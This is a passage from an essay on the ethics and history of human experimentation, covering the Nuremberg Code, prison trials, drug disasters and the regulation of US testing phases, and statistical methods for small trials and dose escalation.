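On 9 December 1946 an American military tribunal in Nuremberg began the trial of 23 German physicians and administrators, many of whom had taken part in experiments on concentration camp prisoners. Several of the doctors argued that their experiments were much like prewar experiments by German and American scientists, and that no international law distinguished legal from illegal experiments. The judges responded by including ten principles in their verdict of 19 August 1947. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Nuremberg Code* gives the full text.

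The first and longest principle makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The subject must be legally able to consent, must be free of force, deceit and other coercion, and must know the purpose, methods and foreseeable dangers of the experiment. Whoever runs the experiment is personally responsible for the quality of the consent. The other principles limit what investigators may do even to people who consent. Animal experiments and knowledge of the disease must come first, and the risk must never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem. Subjects may withdraw if they feel they cannot continue, and the scientist must be ready to stop the experiment at any stage if injury or death seems likely.

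The fifth principle of the Nuremberg Code forbids an experiment if there is reason to believe in advance that it will kill or disable someone, "except, perhaps, in those experiments where the experimental physicians also serve as subjects". The judges did not explain the "perhaps", but they may have had the yellow fever board in mind.

The exception is hard to defend as a general rule. A physician who shares the risk has a strong reason to judge it honestly, and his participation gives others some evidence that he believes what he tells them. But it does not make the agent any less dangerous to them. Lazear's death did not make Dean's infection safer or better informed, and an investigator's courage may make it harder for a subordinate to refuse. A physician may also be willing to take risks that he should not offer to anyone else. The exception makes more sense if it covers only the physician's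 own risk.

### Prisoners as the first to take new drugs

Research on prisoners, which the Code did not ban, grew in the United States after the war. During the war the army had infected inmates of Stateville Penitentiary in Illinois with malaria to test treatments. Jamrozik and Selgelid cite the ethicist Franklin Miller, who found that the researchers had invited the men to volunteer, screened them and watched them closely. He also noted severe reactions and one death. Drug companies later used prisons for first trials in healthy people, and needed more subjects after Congress tightened the rules on testing and consent in 1962.

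Estimates of how widely companies tested drugs on prisoners vary. Prison Legal News' *Panel Suggests Using Prisoners in Drug Trials* cites federal officials as saying that companies tested about 90% of all drugs on prisoners until the early 1970s. That may only mean that most drugs were tested in a prison at some point. *Prisoners as Research Subjects*, an encyclopedia article, cites a 1975 industry survey that counted at least 3,600 prisoners among the first people to receive new drugs. Lemke (1979), in *Competitive Problems in the Drug Industry*, a report to the US Senate, states more cautiously that prisoners were most of the subjects in early trials that offered them no treatment.

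Prisoners were convenient because they ate the same food, kept the same hours and were still there for the follow-up examination. They were also cheap, and one doctor's programme in Alabama paid them $1 for each day of a study. A committee of the state's medical association found poor facilities there, untrained staff doing medical work and inadequate explanations of the risks, although it praised the testing at another Alabama prison. The head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, told Congress in 1975 that students or paid volunteers could provide the same scientific advantages, but at considerable cost and effort.

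*Research Involving Prisoners* (1976), a report by the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which Congress had set up, stopped short of proposing a ban on research in prisons. It recommended that when a study offered prisoners no health benefit, investigators should have to show that they had a compelling reason to use prisoners, that the burden was shared fairly and that participation was highly voluntary. The drug industry's association had testified that there were few alternatives to prisoners, but the commission found that several companies already ran their programmes with volunteers from outside prison.

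Federal rules of 1978 then restricted government-backed research on prisoners to a few categories, such as studies of prison life and treatments likely to help the prisoner, which excluded ordinary phase 1 trials. On 30 May 1980 the FDA extended similar limits to drug companies in *Protection of Human Subjects; Prisoners Used as Subjects in Research* (1980). Prisoners in Michigan who wanted to keep taking part sued, and the FDA suspended its rule in 1981. By then the companies were leaving the prisons anyway. In 2006 an expert panel reconsidered the question and proposed admitting prisoners only to phase 3 trials, the last stage of testing, and then as no more than half of the subjects, according to PharmaTimes' *Drug trials in prisons should be severely limited*.

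### Jonas's order of recruitment

The philosopher Hans Jonas had already argued for something like this in his essay *Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects* (1969). He thought that an experiment wrongs people by using them as things, mere samples for a purpose outside themselves, and that signing a consent form does not put this right. It stops being wrong when subjects adopt the purpose as their own, which requires them to understand the research, care about its aim and be free to refuse.

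Jonas therefore argued that investigators should first approach the people in whom these qualities are strongest, beginning with the research community. They should recruit others with growing reluctance as these qualities weaken, and turn last, if at all, to the poor, the uneducated and the captive. Jonas saw that this reverses the usual practice, since people with little knowledge or freedom are the easiest to recruit. He was even stricter about the sick, and would allow them into experiments only on their own disease.

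One objection is that informed insiders are too few, and too unlike everyone else, to reveal the harm. A fairly rare reaction could have failed to appear among Haffkine's sixty volunteers, and Reed's board ran out of Americans willing to face the mosquitoes. Agramonte was one of the best-informed people in Cuba, but he was immune, so letting the mosquitoes bite him would have shown nothing. The early recipients of the plague vaccine were mostly adult doctors, while the 8,142 people vaccinated in Bombay by October 1897 included more than a thousand children aged ten or under.

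Jonas can reply that he proposed an order of recruitment and did not mean it to end with the insiders. A few dozen people are often enough for a first stage, which looks for common and severe harm, and later stages can include people who resemble the eventual users. He also accepted that his rule would slow research. He thought society may choose slower medical progress, except in an emergency such as an epidemic, but may not speed it up by using people who cannot really refuse.

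I think this reply works for ordinary adults but less well for children. Some child has to go first, and that child may react differently from every adult tested before. No child can identify with the purpose of a trial in the way Jonas required. Testing adults first removes part of the risk to children, and parents and an ethics committee have to judge the rest.

The other objection is that consent may mean little when volunteers are paid or held captive. Benigno signed voluntarily, but he was a new immigrant whom the board was already feeding and housing, and it offered him a large sum. A prisoner in Alabama might agree for a dollar a day because he had few other ways to earn money. Payment can also attract people who are already immune, as the rewards of 1721 did. One of the Spaniards in Cuba resisted both infected mosquitoes and injections of infected blood, and Agramonte concluded that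 he had probably had yellow fever before.

A paid or imprisoned volunteer is not necessarily a victim. The Michigan prisoners went to court to keep their places, and a ban would disregard a poor man's decision while leaving him poor. Investigators can pay for time and inconvenience, promise free treatment for any injury, and let people leave with what they have already earned, which Reed's contract did not allow. These measures work better for free volunteers than for prisoners, because prison authorities control a man's work, safety and release, and an outsider can rarely tell whether he felt able to refuse. The commission's discovery that free volunteers would do the job seems decisive, because companies that do not need prisoners have little reason to rely on consent that is so hard to check.

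### Risk to people who were never asked

Adults may accept danger to themselves for a purpose they share, within limits like those of the Nuremberg Code, but they cannot accept it on behalf of their neighbours. The first mosquito experiments of 1900 took place on an army post with about 1,400 other people. Once Carroll and Dean were ill, any local mosquito that bit them could have carried the infection to someone else. The board recorded no such case, but nobody had asked the other people on the post whether they accepted the risk. Camp Lazear, in an open field a mile from the nearest town, was safer for them.

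None of the Code's ten principles deals with danger to people outside the experiment, and for decades research ethicists paid it little attention. The question arose again when American scientists considered infecting volunteers with Zika virus, which can pass to sexual partners and damage a foetus. In 2017 an ethics panel advised against going ahead for the time being, largely because of this risk. Seema Shah, Jonathan Kimmelman and colleagues argued in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (2018) that people reviewing a study should count the risks to bystanders, reduce them where they can, and approve the study only if its value to society justifies the remaining risks.

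Requiring every bystander's consent would give each of them a veto, the problem van de Poel warned about. People also often impose small risks on one another without asking, for instance by driving. So a slight risk to bystanders probably needs no individual consent, provided that somebody independent of the investigators has judged it to be slight. Neither the volunteers' agreement, however well informed, nor the investigators' willingness to go first helps to justify a serious risk to bystanders.

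Volunteers can protect bystanders by agreeing in advance to stay isolated, as people did in the studies that deliberately infected them with COVID-19. This partly conflicts with their right to withdraw. A volunteer can refuse further tests at any time, but one who is still infectious cannot go home without exposing others. Smallpox patients in Connecticut did expose others when they left hospitals early. Investigators have to explain this limit before the infection, while the volunteer can still say no.

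## Drug disasters and the legal phases of testing, 1935–1970s

In 1935 no American law required a company to test a new drug for safety before selling it, or a researcher to show anyone the results before expanding a trial from ten subjects to ten thousand. Congress and regulators introduced each requirement in response to a disaster over the next three decades.

### The polio vaccines of 1935

Polio is a viral infection that can paralyse or kill, and its summer epidemics struck mainly young children. By 1935 two American teams believed they had a vaccine. Both teams started with spinal cord from infected monkeys. John Kolmer, in Philadelphia, weakened the virus with sodium ricinoleate without killing it. Maurice Brodie and William Park, in New York, used formaldehyde to kill the virus.

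Kolmer began cautiously. After 18 monkeys had stayed well, he and his assistant Anna Rule injected themselves, and then he vaccinated 25 children, including his two sons. Based on these 27 people, Kolmer, Klugh and Rule (1935), in *A Successful Method for Vaccination Against Acute Anterior Poliomyelitis*, called the vaccine "perfectly safe" and recommended it for epidemics. Ten of the children already had antibodies against polio, so they were a poor test of whether the live virus could infect a child who had none.

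Brodie and Park vaccinated themselves and some laboratory staff, then 12 children in July 1934, then 17 more. By October 1935 they had carried out over 2,300 vaccinations, and they too called their vaccine "perfectly safe". In the discussion of their paper, Kolmer replied that more than 400 children in Philadelphia had received his vaccine without harm. Brodie countered that whether a live virus would infect people "can be answered only when thousands have been immunized".

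Brodie was right about the numbers. Kolmer later acknowledged nine cases of polio among 10,725 people who received his vaccine in 1935, or about one in 1,200. At that rate, a test on 27 people would show no cases about 98% of the time, and a test on 400 people about 71% of the time. But nobody was required to expand testing to thousands of people in stages, with a review at each one. In a 1985 account quoted in Vaccines on Trial's *048* (2014), Schaeffer partly blames the newspapers, which turned the work into a race.

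The US Public Health Service thought the evidence too weak to recommend either polio vaccine, but it expected doctors to use them anyway, so it ran a controlled trial of Brodie's in North Carolina and Virginia. Gilliam and Onstott (1936), in *Results of Field Studies with the Brodie Poliomyelitis Vaccine*, report that parents of 1,452 children applied. The investigators selected 766 children for vaccination by taking roughly the second half of each doctor's alphabetical list, but only 458 turned up. Some parents had put a child on several lists to improve the odds, and at least ten children in the control group got the vaccine. Half of the vaccinated children had a local reaction such as lasting pain or swelling. One two-year-old stopped breathing within 30 seconds of the injection and needed artificial respiration for 10 to 15 minutes.

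No child in either group caught polio, so the trial could not show whether the vaccine protected anyone. Polio was uncommon in those towns that summer, at 74 cases per 100,000 children. Gilliam and Onstott calculated that at this rate they would have needed about 15,000 children to show that a perfect vaccine worked, and about 27,000 for a vaccine that was 80% effective.

James Leake, who had planned that trial, meanwhile collected 12 cases of paralytic polio, six of them fatal, in young people who had fallen ill one to two weeks after a dose of one of the vaccines. None of them lived near an epidemic, and the paralysis tended to begin near the injection site, a pattern that was hard to attribute to coincidence. The evidence was much stronger against Kolmer's vaccine than against Brodie's. Leake called Kolmer a murderer to his face at a meeting in St Louis in November 1935, according to the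 virologist Thomas Rivers in Benison's *Tom Rivers* (1967). New York's health officials stopped the vaccinations there in December. Park protested that he had seen one death and one doubtful case among 9,000 children, the Auckland Star's *Virus Vaccine* (1935) reported. Three years later, Kolmer conceded that both vaccines were "too dangerous for use", in a passage that Vaccines on Trial's *073* (2014) reprints.

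Rivers had doubted Brodie's results before the vaccinations began but had kept quiet, partly to spare the elderly Park's feelings. When asked why the authorities had not intervened, he answered that "the law winks when a reputable man wants to do a scientific experiment". His colleague Peter Olitsky had begun to re-test both vaccines in monkeys. The vaccine could give the animals polio if the formaldehyde acted too briefly, but it rarely protected them if the formaldehyde acted long enough to kill the virus. Jonas Salk faced the same problem in the 1950s.

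### Elixir Sulfanilamide

In the 1930s, doctors treated streptococcal infections such as strep throat with sulfanilamide tablets and powder. In June 1937, a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted the drug as a liquid. The firm's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, a relative of antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the firm then sent out 633 shipments (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). Nobody tested it on animals first or checked the medical journals, which had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys.

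The first bottles went out in early September, and on 11 October the American Medical Association heard of deaths in Oklahoma. The company sent telegrams asking for the product back, but did not mention that it could kill until the FDA insisted. Almost all the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists then went looking for it. Many doctors and druggists had kept poor records, and one prescription identified the patient only as "Betty Jane, 9 months old". The searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Those six killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats, and Watkins killed himself.

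Selling an untested poison was legal. The FDA could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none. If Massengill had called it a solution, the agency would have had no power over it. The harm was so common and so quick that even the smallest first stage of testing would almost certainly have revealed it.

### What the 1938 Act left open

Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. This was the first legal checkpoint in American drug testing, but a weak one. According to Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, the FDA had 60 days to object, extendable to 180, and if it did nothing the company could start selling. The Act required "all methods reasonably applicable" without naming any, and it did not require animal tests before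 human ones. Companies also did not have to prove that a drug worked or report harms that appeared after it went on sale.

The greatest weakness was that the review came only after testing, before a drug went on sale. *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation* (Nightingale, 1981) points out that a company did not have to notify the FDA that it was testing a drug on people. For experimental drugs, the rules of December 1938 required little more than a signed statement from an expert that he had adequate facilities and that only he, or people under his direction, would use the drug. William Goodrich, a former FDA lawyer, recalled that a company doctor would hand out samples to local physicians, and one of them would write back, "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine."

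### Salk's trials, 1952–54

Jonas Salk, at the University of Pittsburgh, used formaldehyde to kill all three types of polio virus, which researchers could now grow in tissue cultures. Vaccines came under a separate licensing law, so in practice Salk and the charity that paid for his work, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, decided when to enlarge the trials. At least until the final step, they enlarged the trials in far smaller steps than Kolmer and Brodie had.

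| When and where | People who received the vaccine |
|---|---|
| 1952, Watson Home, children who had already had polio | 43 |
| 1952, Watson Home, adult staff | about 50 |
| 1952, Polk State School, children and staff | 161 |
| By the end of 1953, Pittsburgh area | about 1,000 in total |
| Early 1954, Pittsburgh schoolchildren | about 7,500 |
| April to June 1954, national field trial | about 441,000 |

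The figures for 1952 come from the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette. The first 43 children were well chosen, because their earlier illness had probably made them immune to at least one type of the virus, though they could still catch another. Polk was a public institution for children with mental disabilities, the kind of subjects Hans Jonas would have approached last. The University of Pittsburgh's *The Jonas Salk Legacy at Pitt* describes everyone in these early trials as a brave volunteer, which can hardly be true of the Polk children.

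State and county health officers, who would be held responsible for the national trial, thought 1,000 people were too few to show that the vaccine was safe. They proposed intermediate trials of 10,000 and 50,000 people, which would have delayed the national trial by a year, according to Time's *Medicine*. Salk instead vaccinated almost 5,000 more children in just over five weeks, then began vaccinating another 2,500 with commercially made vaccine. The national trial that followed was nearly 60 times as large.

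Most of the 1.8 million children in the national polio vaccine trial received no injection and served only for comparison. The trial used two designs. In some areas, doctors vaccinated children in the second year of school and compared them with the years above and below. Several health departments refused to use this design because a doctor who knew that a child had received the vaccine might hesitate to diagnose polio. In their areas, children were randomly assigned to receive injections of vaccine or salt water, and nobody involved in the diagnosis knew which a child had received. About 210,000 children received salt water.

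The trial had to be large because polio was rare. In *The Biggest Public Health Experiment Ever*, Meier supposes that there are 50 cases a year per 100,000 children and that a vaccine halves the risk. Two groups of 40,000 would produce about 20 cases and 10, a difference that could easily be chance. Two groups of 100,000 would produce 50 and 25, which would be persuasive. In the areas that used salt-water injections as a placebo, the real trial found 115 paralytic cases among 201,229 children who completed the placebo series and 33 among 200,745 who completed the vaccine series. *Evaluation of the 1954 Poliomyelitis Vaccine Field Trial* puts the protection against paralysis there at 72%. The investigators also checked the children and their families for polio in the weeks around the injections and found no sign that the vaccine had infected anyone.

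### The Cutter incident

The government licensed the vaccine as soon as these results came out, in April 1955. Cutter Laboratories of California was one of the licensed companies, and some of its batches contained live virus (*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*). Officials withdrew Cutter's vaccine about two weeks later. *Wrong About Polio* (Harrison, 2018) reports 204 cases of paralytic polio and 10 deaths. Some counts are much lower because they include only the vaccinated. More than half of the victims were relatives and neighbours who had caught the virus from vaccinated children, as the servants near Hertford had caught smallpox from Mary Batt.

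The third of the five conditions for staged testing had not been met, because the tested product did not resemble what came later. Eli Lilly and Parke-Davis had made the vaccine for the 1954 trial, so its results were good evidence about their vaccine but very little evidence about the first batches from another factory. Haffkine's plague vaccine had failed in the same way at Mulkowal in 1902. The recipe was sound both times, but nobody had tested the batch on a few people before giving it to many.

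Companies tested their batches in the laboratory, but a small sample can easily miss low-level contamination. Suppose a 200-litre batch contains one live virus particle per litre, scattered at random. A technician who examines half a litre will miss the virus about 61% of the time. The company then releases the batch as 200,000 doses of one cubic centimetre, the amount Salk injected, and about 200 of them contain live virus.

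The government tightened its rules on making and releasing vaccines after the incident. *Exploring the Development of Vaccine Platforms* also describes a small first-stage trial from 1965, in which researchers gave a few children a killed vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common lung infection. About 65% of them later caught RSV, and 80% of those went to hospital. The harm was frequent enough to be clear without a large trial.

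### Thalidomide

Thalidomide was a popular sleeping pill in Europe until 1961, when doctors discovered that it caused severe birth defects, and sometimes death, in babies whose mothers had taken it early in pregnancy. In the United States, a 1938 law required a safety review before a new drug could be sold. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the thalidomide application at the FDA, was not satisfied with the drug's safety, so it never went on sale there.

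The drug reached American patients anyway. While the application was pending, the company sent samples to thousands of doctors, who gave the drug to patients without telling them it was experimental. When the FDA later questioned the doctors, it found that many had not understood this themselves. Nightingale writes that the doctors prescribed it "under the guise of research". Junod reports an estimate that more than a dozen babies in the United States were affected.

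The programme had almost none of the features of a stage of testing. The company had not set the size of the group or the period of observation, and no one had to review results before more doctors received samples. Even a conscientious doctor might have missed the harm, because the patient slept well and the injury appeared months later in her child.

### The 1962 amendments and the three phases

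Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1958, at first about prices. Companies defended their prices by citing the cost of research, which led the senators to ask about the research itself. Kefauver's bill was stuck until the news about thalidomide broke. Congress then passed it unanimously as the Drug Amendments of 1962.

The amendments required companies to prove that a drug worked, with "adequate and well-controlled" studies, as well as that it was safe. A company could no longer sell a drug just because the FDA had not objected. Companies also had to give the FDA their animal results, manufacturing details and trial plan, then wait 30 days before starting the first human trial. Investigators had to supervise the trial personally, could not pass the drug on to other doctors, and had to tell patients that it was experimental. The FDA also gained the power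 to set manufacturing standards.

Researchers had been describing stages of drug testing since the 1940s. The FDA's regulations of 1963 turned these into three legal phases. The present version, in the eCFR, keeps the same structure:

| Phase | Usual size | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80 healthy volunteers or patients | Find out what the body does with the drug, and which side effects appear as the dose rises |
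| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Test in controlled studies whether the drug works against a particular disease, and look for common short-term side effects |
| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Gather enough evidence to weigh benefits against risks and to write the instructions for doctors |

Researchers use the results of each phase to plan the next. Phase 1, for example, has to yield enough information about doses to design a sound phase 2 trial. Nightingale estimated in 1981 that about 90% of experimental drugs never got beyond phase 2. Developers of COVID-19 vaccines overlapped the phases in 2020 to save time.

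Monitoring after a drug's release has to find the reactions that are too rare to show up in phase 3. Before 1962, a manufacturer that learned of such reactions could keep them secret. The 1962 amendments required manufacturers to report them and allowed the FDA to withdraw a drug. Studies of drugs already on the market are now often called phase 4. Monitoring depends on doctors noticing that a drug and an illness are connected, which is easier when the illness is new and strange than when the drug causes extra cases of a common one.

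Congress also required the FDA to re-examine the drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. According to the FDA, nearly 40% of these products were not effective, and it eventually removed more than 1,000 drugs and drug combinations from the market.

### The cost of delay

Testing delays good drugs as well as bad ones, and people can die while they wait. In Salk's trial, 57 in 100,000 children who received salt water developed paralytic polio, compared with 16 in 100,000 who received the vaccine. At those rates, vaccinating a million children prevented about 410 cases in one season, twice the Cutter toll. The extra year of trials that the health officers wanted would have allowed that many cases for every million children left unvaccinated. It would not have prevented the Cutter incident, because Cutter had not yet made the faulty batches. Giving each new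 manufacturer's first batches to a few thousand children and waiting a few weeks would have allowed far fewer cases, with at least some chance of catching the fault.

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the 1962 amendments in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced more than 40 new chemical compounds a year as drugs in the decade before 1962, but only about 16 a year in the rest of the 1960s. Peltzman estimated how many new drugs the growth of the market should have produced, and attributed the shortfall to the law. He found little evidence that the missing drugs would mostly have been useless. He concluded that the amendments imposed a net cost on consumers equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

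Around the same time, the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and popularised the term "drug lag". He found that in the decade after 1962, almost four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as were available only in the United States. Critics of the FDA added that its officials had a reason to be slow, because newspapers can photograph the victims of a harmful drug, while people who die for lack of a good one rarely know that it exists.

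Defenders of the law replied that a count of new drugs does not measure how much patients benefit. The FDA's removal of ineffective products supports this only in part, because many of those products were mixtures of older drugs and Peltzman had counted new compounds. A better reply is that drug research was slowing in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. American regulation may therefore explain a good part of the decline, but not all of it.

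Britain's lead in introducing new drugs also harmed some patients. Practolol, a heart drug that British doctors used in the early 1970s and the FDA never approved, damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it. But other drugs of the same type, the beta blockers, prevent deaths after heart attacks, and American patients waited years for some of them. In 1977, an expert panel appointed by the US health secretary concluded that approval before sale was "fundamentally sound" but that the FDA needed to carry it out much better. The panel also wanted the agency to have more authority over drugs already on the market.

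Later estimates try to compare the harm from delaying useful drugs with the harm from approving unsafe ones. From 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, which shortened its reviews. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster access saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved in that period and later withdrawn took at most about 56,000. This is good evidence that the old reviews were too slow, but weak evidence about the trials themselves, since companies still had to complete all three phases.

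Regulators conventionally accept a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass a trial by luck. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the harm of approving a bad drug against the harm of rejecting a good one, disease by disease. They calculated that regulators should accept a chance of more than 20% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments. For prostate cancer, which most patients survive for years, they calculated a figure of about 1%, stricter than the usual rule.

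## What a small trial can show and how fast to expand

When a small trial ends without harming anyone, testers want to know how dangerous the agent could still be. The usual 2.5% limit on false approvals does not cover this risk, because it concerns drugs that do not work. Statisticians developed most of the methods for estimating the risk between the 1940s and the 1990s, along with rules for raising doses and deciding when to stop.

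### The rule of three

Suppose an agent harms each person with probability p, independently of everyone else. The chance that it spares one person is 1 − p, and the chance that it spares all n people in a trial is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the risk, the less likely a clean result becomes. The risk at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

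When a small trial ends without harm, statisticians can still calculate an upper 95% confidence limit for the risk. If the true risk were any higher than this limit, fewer than one in twenty trials of the same size would end without harm.

For trials of more than about 30 people, p is about 3/n. Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3. Even for 20 people the approximation is close, giving 15% when the exact figure is 14%. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in a paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues thought surgeons still needed reminding of it in 1995, when they published *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

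The exact formula gives these limits for some of the trials described earlier and for two typical sizes of modern drug trial:

| Trial | People without the harm | Highest risk at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Newgate, 1721 (deaths among susceptible prisoners) | 5 | 45% |
| Nettleton's inoculations (deaths, leaving out the Symson girl) | about 60 | 5% |
| A phase 1 trial at the top of the usual range | 80 | 3.7% |
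| A large phase 3 trial | 3,000 | 0.1% |

Natural smallpox killed about one in six of the people who caught it, so the Newgate result could not even show that inoculation was safer than the disease. Nettleton's result could, because his limit of 5% was far below the 22% death rate he had counted for natural smallpox. Counting the Symson girl's death as caused by inoculation raises the limit only to about 7%.

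As the last row of the table shows, a drug that injures no one in a trial of 3,000 people could still carry a risk of 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 injuries if a million people took it. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take a clean trial of about 30,000 people. A tester who wants more certainty needs an even bigger trial. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends the exact formula partly because it works at other confidence levels. At 99%, for example, the limit is about 4.6/n.

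Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series reported an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. The true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% in the largest series and 12% in the smallest. One of the reports had nonetheless called keyhole surgery the method of choice for removing an appendix.

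The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who meet a claim of "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, in how many patients and for how long. And the rule is of little use for a harm that also has other causes. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, calculated that 1,250 patients without liver trouble would put the risk below 2.4 per 1,000. But it also estimated that about 16 patients in a group that size would have liver trouble whatever painkiller they received, so its design includes a comparison group of similar size.

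### What the testers already know

A confidence limit leaves out everything testers knew before the trial. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, think this is a mistake. They use an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand in which radiologists replace a contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up on X-rays. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients who received the new agent had such a reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old one's.

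Winkler and colleagues instead use Bayesian statistics, which start from a probability for each possible level of risk and revise those probabilities as results come in. In their example, a doctor expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and is 95% sure that it is less than five times as risky. After 167 clean results, this doctor would be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%, and would put the next patient's risk at 0.022%.

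The second figure is hard to believe. The old agent would have produced 167 clean results about 78% of the time, so the trial was very weak evidence that the new one is better, yet the doctor now thinks it seven times safer. The cause is the mathematical curve fitted to the doctor's opinion. Before anyone had received the agent, the curve already gave about a two-in-three chance that its risk was below one in a million, which few doctors would have meant. Winkler and colleagues are still right that it is wasteful to treat a product much like a familiar one as a complete unknown. But earlier knowledge helps only to the extent that the new product resembles the old one. A doctor who judged Elixir Sulfanilamide by the record of sulfanilamide tablets would have been wrongly confident that it was safe.

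### The 3+3 rule

In most first trials, investigators hope to see no serious harm, but phase 1 cancer trials look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. This is because older cancer drugs kill dividing cells, including healthy ones, and doctors have assumed that a dose strong enough to work will also be toxic. The patients are usually people with late-stage cancer whom other treatments have failed. Investigators count "dose-limiting toxicities", which are serious reactions that interfere with normal activities and need treatment.

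The most common way to raise the dose in these trials is the "3+3" rule. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* (Jaki, Clive and Weir, 2013) traces it to a pharmacology course held in Brussels in May 1972. Three patients receive a dose, typically at least a week apart. If none of them has a dose-limiting reaction, the next three patients receive the next dose up. If two or three have one, escalation stops. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of those three has a dose-limiting reaction.

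So there are two ways to move up. With a risk p at the current dose, the first three patients all escape with probability (1 − p)³. Alternatively, one of the three reacts, with probability 3p(1 − p)², and the next three all escape, with probability (1 − p)³. Together:

chance of moving up = (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)²(1 − p)³

This comes to 91% at a dose that harms one patient in ten, 49% at a dose that harms three in ten, and 17% at a dose that harms half. The rule therefore usually passes mild doses and stops very toxic ones, but it is about as likely to pass a dose with a 30% risk as to stop it. About 8% of the time, a trial will get past a dose that harms 30% of patients and then past one that harms 50%.

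Storer (1989), in *Design and Analysis of Phase I Clinical Trials*, calls the development of the 3+3 rule "largely ad hoc" and points out that nothing in it makes a trial stop near any particular level of risk. He took one in three as the risk doctors seemed to be aiming for. In the most favourable setting he modelled, 39% of 3+3 trials stopped at a dose that harmed 27% of patients, and 40% stopped at the next dose, which harmed half. Investigators often recommend the dose below the one where they stopped, which corrects some of the overshoot but makes the other trials too cautious.

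No rule could do very well with so few patients. Jaki and colleagues calculate that if one patient in a group of three reacts, the true risk could be anything from 0.8% to 90.6%. With two reactions in six patients, the range is still 4.3% to 77.7%. The 3+3 rule makes this worse because it bases the decision about each dose only on the group that received it, without using the results from lower doses.

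Many trials raise the dose using the "modified Fibonacci" sequence, in which the dose first doubles and then rises by 67%, 50%, 40% and finally 33% at every further step. The name comes from the Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8), whose ratios also shrink at first. The starting dose is normally far below anything dangerous, so a large first step is unlikely to do harm. Smaller percentage increases later make it less likely that the trial will jump from a tolerable dose to a very toxic one.

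### Continual reassessment

A patient who joins a cancer trial may hope to benefit from the drug, and too low a dose wastes that chance. *Continual reassessment method* (1990) proposed a design to address this problem. The investigators first choose a target, such as a 25% risk of a dose-limiting reaction. They then give each new patient, or small group, the dose whose estimated risk, based on all the evidence so far, is closest to the target.

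This requires a mathematical model linking dose to risk, so that a result at one dose can change the estimate for the others. Suppose there are three doses, and the investigators begin by considering three possible patterns of risk equally likely. (Real trials use a continuous family of curves, usually controlled by a single number.)

| | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild pattern | 5% | 10% | 25% |
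| Middle pattern | 10% | 25% | 45% |
| Harsh pattern | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Average before the trial | 13% | 27% | 45% |
| After no reactions in 3 patients at dose 1 | 11% | 23% | 41% |
| Then 1 reaction in 3 patients at dose 2 | 12% | 25% | 44% |
| Or 2 reactions in 3 patients at dose 2 | 17% | 34% | 54% |

The average before the trial points to dose 2, but in practice investigators usually start at the lowest dose. If three patients at that dose have no reactions, the mild pattern becomes more likely, because that result is most probable under it. The investigators multiply each pattern's weight by the probability of the result under that pattern, then rescale the weights to add up to 100%. The new weights are 43% for the mild pattern, 36% for the middle one and 21% for the harsh one. The new averages still point to dose 2, so the next three patients receive it.

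If one of those three reacts, the estimate for dose 2 is 25%, which is the target, so the next group gets the same dose. If two react, the estimate for dose 1 is closer to the target than the estimate for dose 2, so the trial moves down to dose 1. Both decisions also use the results from dose 1.

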